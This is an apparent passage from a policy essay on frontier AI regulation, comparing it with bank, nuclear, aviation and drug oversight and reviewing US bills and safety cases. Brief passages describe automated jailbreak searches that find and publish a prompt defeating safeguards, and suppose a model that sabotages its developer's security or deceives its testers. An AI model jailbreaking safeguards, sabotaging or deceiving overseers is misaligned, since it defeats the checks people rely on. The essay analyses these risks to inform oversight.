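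The revenue test does not appear to have changed since. California's 2026 session instead produced two laws on AI auditing, described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists which companies to cover as an open question for California.

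Revenue is a worse measure than spending. A laboratory that has no product and spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money on research would be well over Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. But because it has no revenue, it would fall outside California's stricter class unless an affiliate's sales brought it in. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, in which case the laboratory's classification would depend partly on who financed it.

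### Why size tracks harm in banking but often not in AI

A large bank's failure does more damage largely because other institutions have lent it more. Suppose a failing bank owes five others €10 billion each and can repay only 70%. Each lender loses €3 billion, and any with less capital than that fails too. If the bank and its debts had been a tenth of the size, each lender would have lost €300 million and probably survived. G-SIB scores are based on this link between a bank's balance sheet and other institutions' losses.

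Part of the risk from AI works the same way. If hundreds of millions of people and many businesses use one company's system, an attack that makes it malfunction could disrupt all of them at once. Company size is a reasonable guide to that risk, and the number of users is a better one.

Company size is a poor guide to the harm one person could do with a capable model. Instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous from a company with 30 employees as from one with 30,000. A small company may also catch up within a few years. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the compute it requires halves every eight months, the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a company could match the result for $125 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that smaller companies' models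 may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier companies will still need supervision, because new kinds of danger will probably appear there first. This justifies an entity-based tier for those companies, but such a tier offers no protection from the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

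Theft reveals a similar limit. A group that steals a model may have no revenue, no research budget and no intention of obeying a regulator. The rules can only help before the theft, by requiring the developer to protect the weights.

Entity-based rules can cover models that a company keeps for internal use, which a law triggered by public release would miss. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The revenue test is again a weakness, because a laboratory that keeps all its models to itself may have nothing to sell and so fall below the threshold.

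### AI has no equivalent of bank capital

Capital works as a safeguard in banking because a bank's losses are financial and its shareholders can bear them. An AI company with $8 billion in reserve could likewise pay for $5 billion of damage to computer systems, but the money could not bring back people killed in an epidemic or retrieve a dangerous model that strangers have copied.

Liability for damages can still influence what a company does before an accident. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a government could require insurance so that developers can pay. American nuclear operators already have to buy insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund. But insurers need to estimate how likely a loss is, and a company that would be bankrupted many times over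 by a $100 billion disaster has little more to fear from a $1 trillion one.

The closest equivalent to a capital buffer may be a safety margin, which requires a developer to stop or add protection well before a model becomes dangerous. A supervisor can measure a bank's remaining capital in euros, but Anthropic dropped its safety margin because nobody could measure well enough how far a model was from becoming dangerous.

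### Evaluators inside AI companies

Constant supervision is a more promising part of the banking and nuclear precedents. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the largest American banks, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at power reactors. With a team of 20 at each of five to eight AI companies, a regulator would need only 100 to 160 people, though it would have to hire them in a very competitive labour market.

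As of December 4, 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and all would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding federal safety standards, before internal as well as external use |
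| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these proposals is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also let the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which in effect would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research.

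Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, the training compute needed for a given capability will have fallen to about a fifth by then. The emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but officials would not yet have evaluators inside the companies to tell them when to use it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for evaluators inside AI laboratories and for government power to block risky training. Support from a company that would be supervised is encouraging, but how much the evaluators can do will depend on the details. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a bill Anthropic was circulating could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.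 Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An evaluator who works inside the company can see how staff use a model months before the public hears of it. Periodic visits would miss much of this use, because a developer can start using a new model between visits. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked for independent checks before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026).

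A resident nuclear inspector can check a plant against the temperatures, pressures and tests stated in its licence. An AI evaluator has no comparable list. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not determine whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. Bank examiners are probably the better model for AI, because they often have to judge whether management understands its own risks. But examiners did not force Silicon Valley Bank to fix known problems in time. AI evaluators therefore need the authority to stop a deployment, and superiors who will support them when they use it.

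Close contact also makes supervisors sympathetic to the companies they watch, or keen to work for them. The NRC rotates its inspectors to limit that sympathy. Rotation will be harder in AI because, as Smith found, machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government. The field is small enough that, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. A regulator would need rules about such moves, even though these ones are not evidence of bias.

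The two bills that rely on outside verification organisations make recruitment easier, because these organisations can pay more than the government. But a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier can look for a lenient one. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so evidence of whether developers do this may come before any of the bills passes.

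### Could rival states grade each other's AI rules?

Under the RCAP programme, Basel Committee members grade one another's banking rules against an agreed text. No such text exists for frontier AI. If the United States, China and others wrote one, assessors could check whether each country's rules meet it, for example by requiring companies to report serious incidents and protect model weights. They could do this from published laws, without seeing any company's secrets.

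RCAP assessors don't check whether banks obey the rules. That omission matters far more between rival countries, because a government could earn the top grade for a strict law and quietly exempt its military laboratories. Rivals might also mark each other down for political reasons, or agree to be lenient. Even Basel's members, who share an interest in stable banks, delay their rules when they think others will. A country that believes it is in a race for military advantage has a stronger reason to delay.

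Peer grading looks more useful among allies, or among American states with similar laws, where a low grade might embarrass a legislature into closing a gap. Between rivals, it could help each side understand the other's rules and spot missing ones, but it would give neither much reason to trust the other.

### Severity grades need a defined function

Aviation grades depend on engineers knowing what a system is for, where the aircraft will fly and who will operate it, so that they can trace the effects of a failure.

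A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and check a drug dose for the next. If its class depended on the worst effect of a wrong answer in any use, every capable model would be in the top class and the classes would not distinguish between them. A regulator could instead grade each use, classing drug-dose checks as hazardous and poems as minor. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, he complained that it gave too little weight to whether companies deployed models in high-risk settings.

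Grading by use has its own problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A hospital that deploys a model also cannot tell whether training has made the model deceptive, and the developer is better placed to check.

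**Failure rates** are also harder to apply to AI models than to aircraft parts, because hostile users deliberately try to cause failures when they will do the most harm. Suppose a random prompt gets past a model's safeguards once in 100,000 attempts. A program that tries 300,000 different prompts has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, if the attempts are independent. The program's owner can then publish that prompt, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100% until the developer responds.

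Ordinary use also provides fewer independent trials than there are conversations, because all copies of a model share the same flaws, like two cockpit channels running the same program. A billion harmless conversations are weak evidence of how the model would behave given a real opportunity to sabotage its developer's security, since that opportunity may arise in only a few of them. The developer has usually replaced the model by the time the evidence accumulates.

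Severity grades could still work for parts of an AI system that have a defined job, such as a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons or a mechanism for shutting down an agent. A regulator could ask what happens if such a part fails, forbid designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, and require people other than its developers to test it. Somebody outside the company should approve the severity rating, since Boeing's low rating for MCAS undermined all the work based on it.

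### Certification is slower than model releases

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017, even though the aircraft was a new version of an old design. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and within a few months its much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding. At that pace, a developer would replace its model about a dozen times in five years.

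A regulator could certify only what has changed since the last approval, as the FAA does for new versions of aircraft. This saves time if small changes have small effects. But the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX was a small change with large effects, and further training can also give a model abilities that its testers never examined. A regulator may also want a slower pace. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, which is long enough for some tests but far too short for anything like aircraft certification.

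Drug regulation is the usual example of a system that makes companies wait for tests. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call it approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies test more, and more carefully, when they need the results to get permission. They also have reason to behave well because they will need approval for later products. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers because they release models so often.

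Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions under which approval regulation works for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company responsible for it. It knows many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and has statistical methods for measuring them. It can see that trials are taking place, and a company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret. The number of companies is also manageable.

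Frontier AI meets the last condition easily, and the regulator can identify the main developers. The product is harder to define, and several companies may share the work of training, modifying and deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms, meaning nobody can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. A developer can run a test privately and repeat it until the result looks good, whereas drug companies must register their trials. The FDA can also take a drug off the market, but no regulator can withdraw a model's weights once they have been published.

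These objections count more against copying the FDA than against requiring permission at all. A regulator could make developers register tests in advance and let evaluators watch them. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of the obstacles. The MONITOR Act's sponsor would start licensing before then, so early licences would rest largely on the judgement of officials and verifiers. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

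### Safety cases

When a regulator cannot say in advance which tests prove a system safe, it can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and it extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

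A safety case for an AI model might claim that releasing it will not help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks certain dangerous knowledge, that safeguards stop users from extracting what it does have, and that staff would quickly notice if someone got past the safeguards. Each claim needs evidence, such as results from tests in which people tried to defeat the safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

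A safety case suits frontier AI better than a fixed list of tests because its argument can change with the model. The reviewer can also see which claim the whole argument depends on. If that claim is that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm, the case no longer holds once a more capable model arrives.

The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

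Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For many claims about AI, nobody can justify a figure like 95%. Independent safeguards help because one false claim does not defeat the whole case. However, a model that deceives its testers could make several claims false at once.

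A regulator can reduce the bias by paying a second team to write the case against release and giving it the same access the developer has. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report come close to this, but Anthropic allowed them voluntarily. Evaluators inside the companies could do such reviews under a legal mandate and look for evidence that the developer left out.
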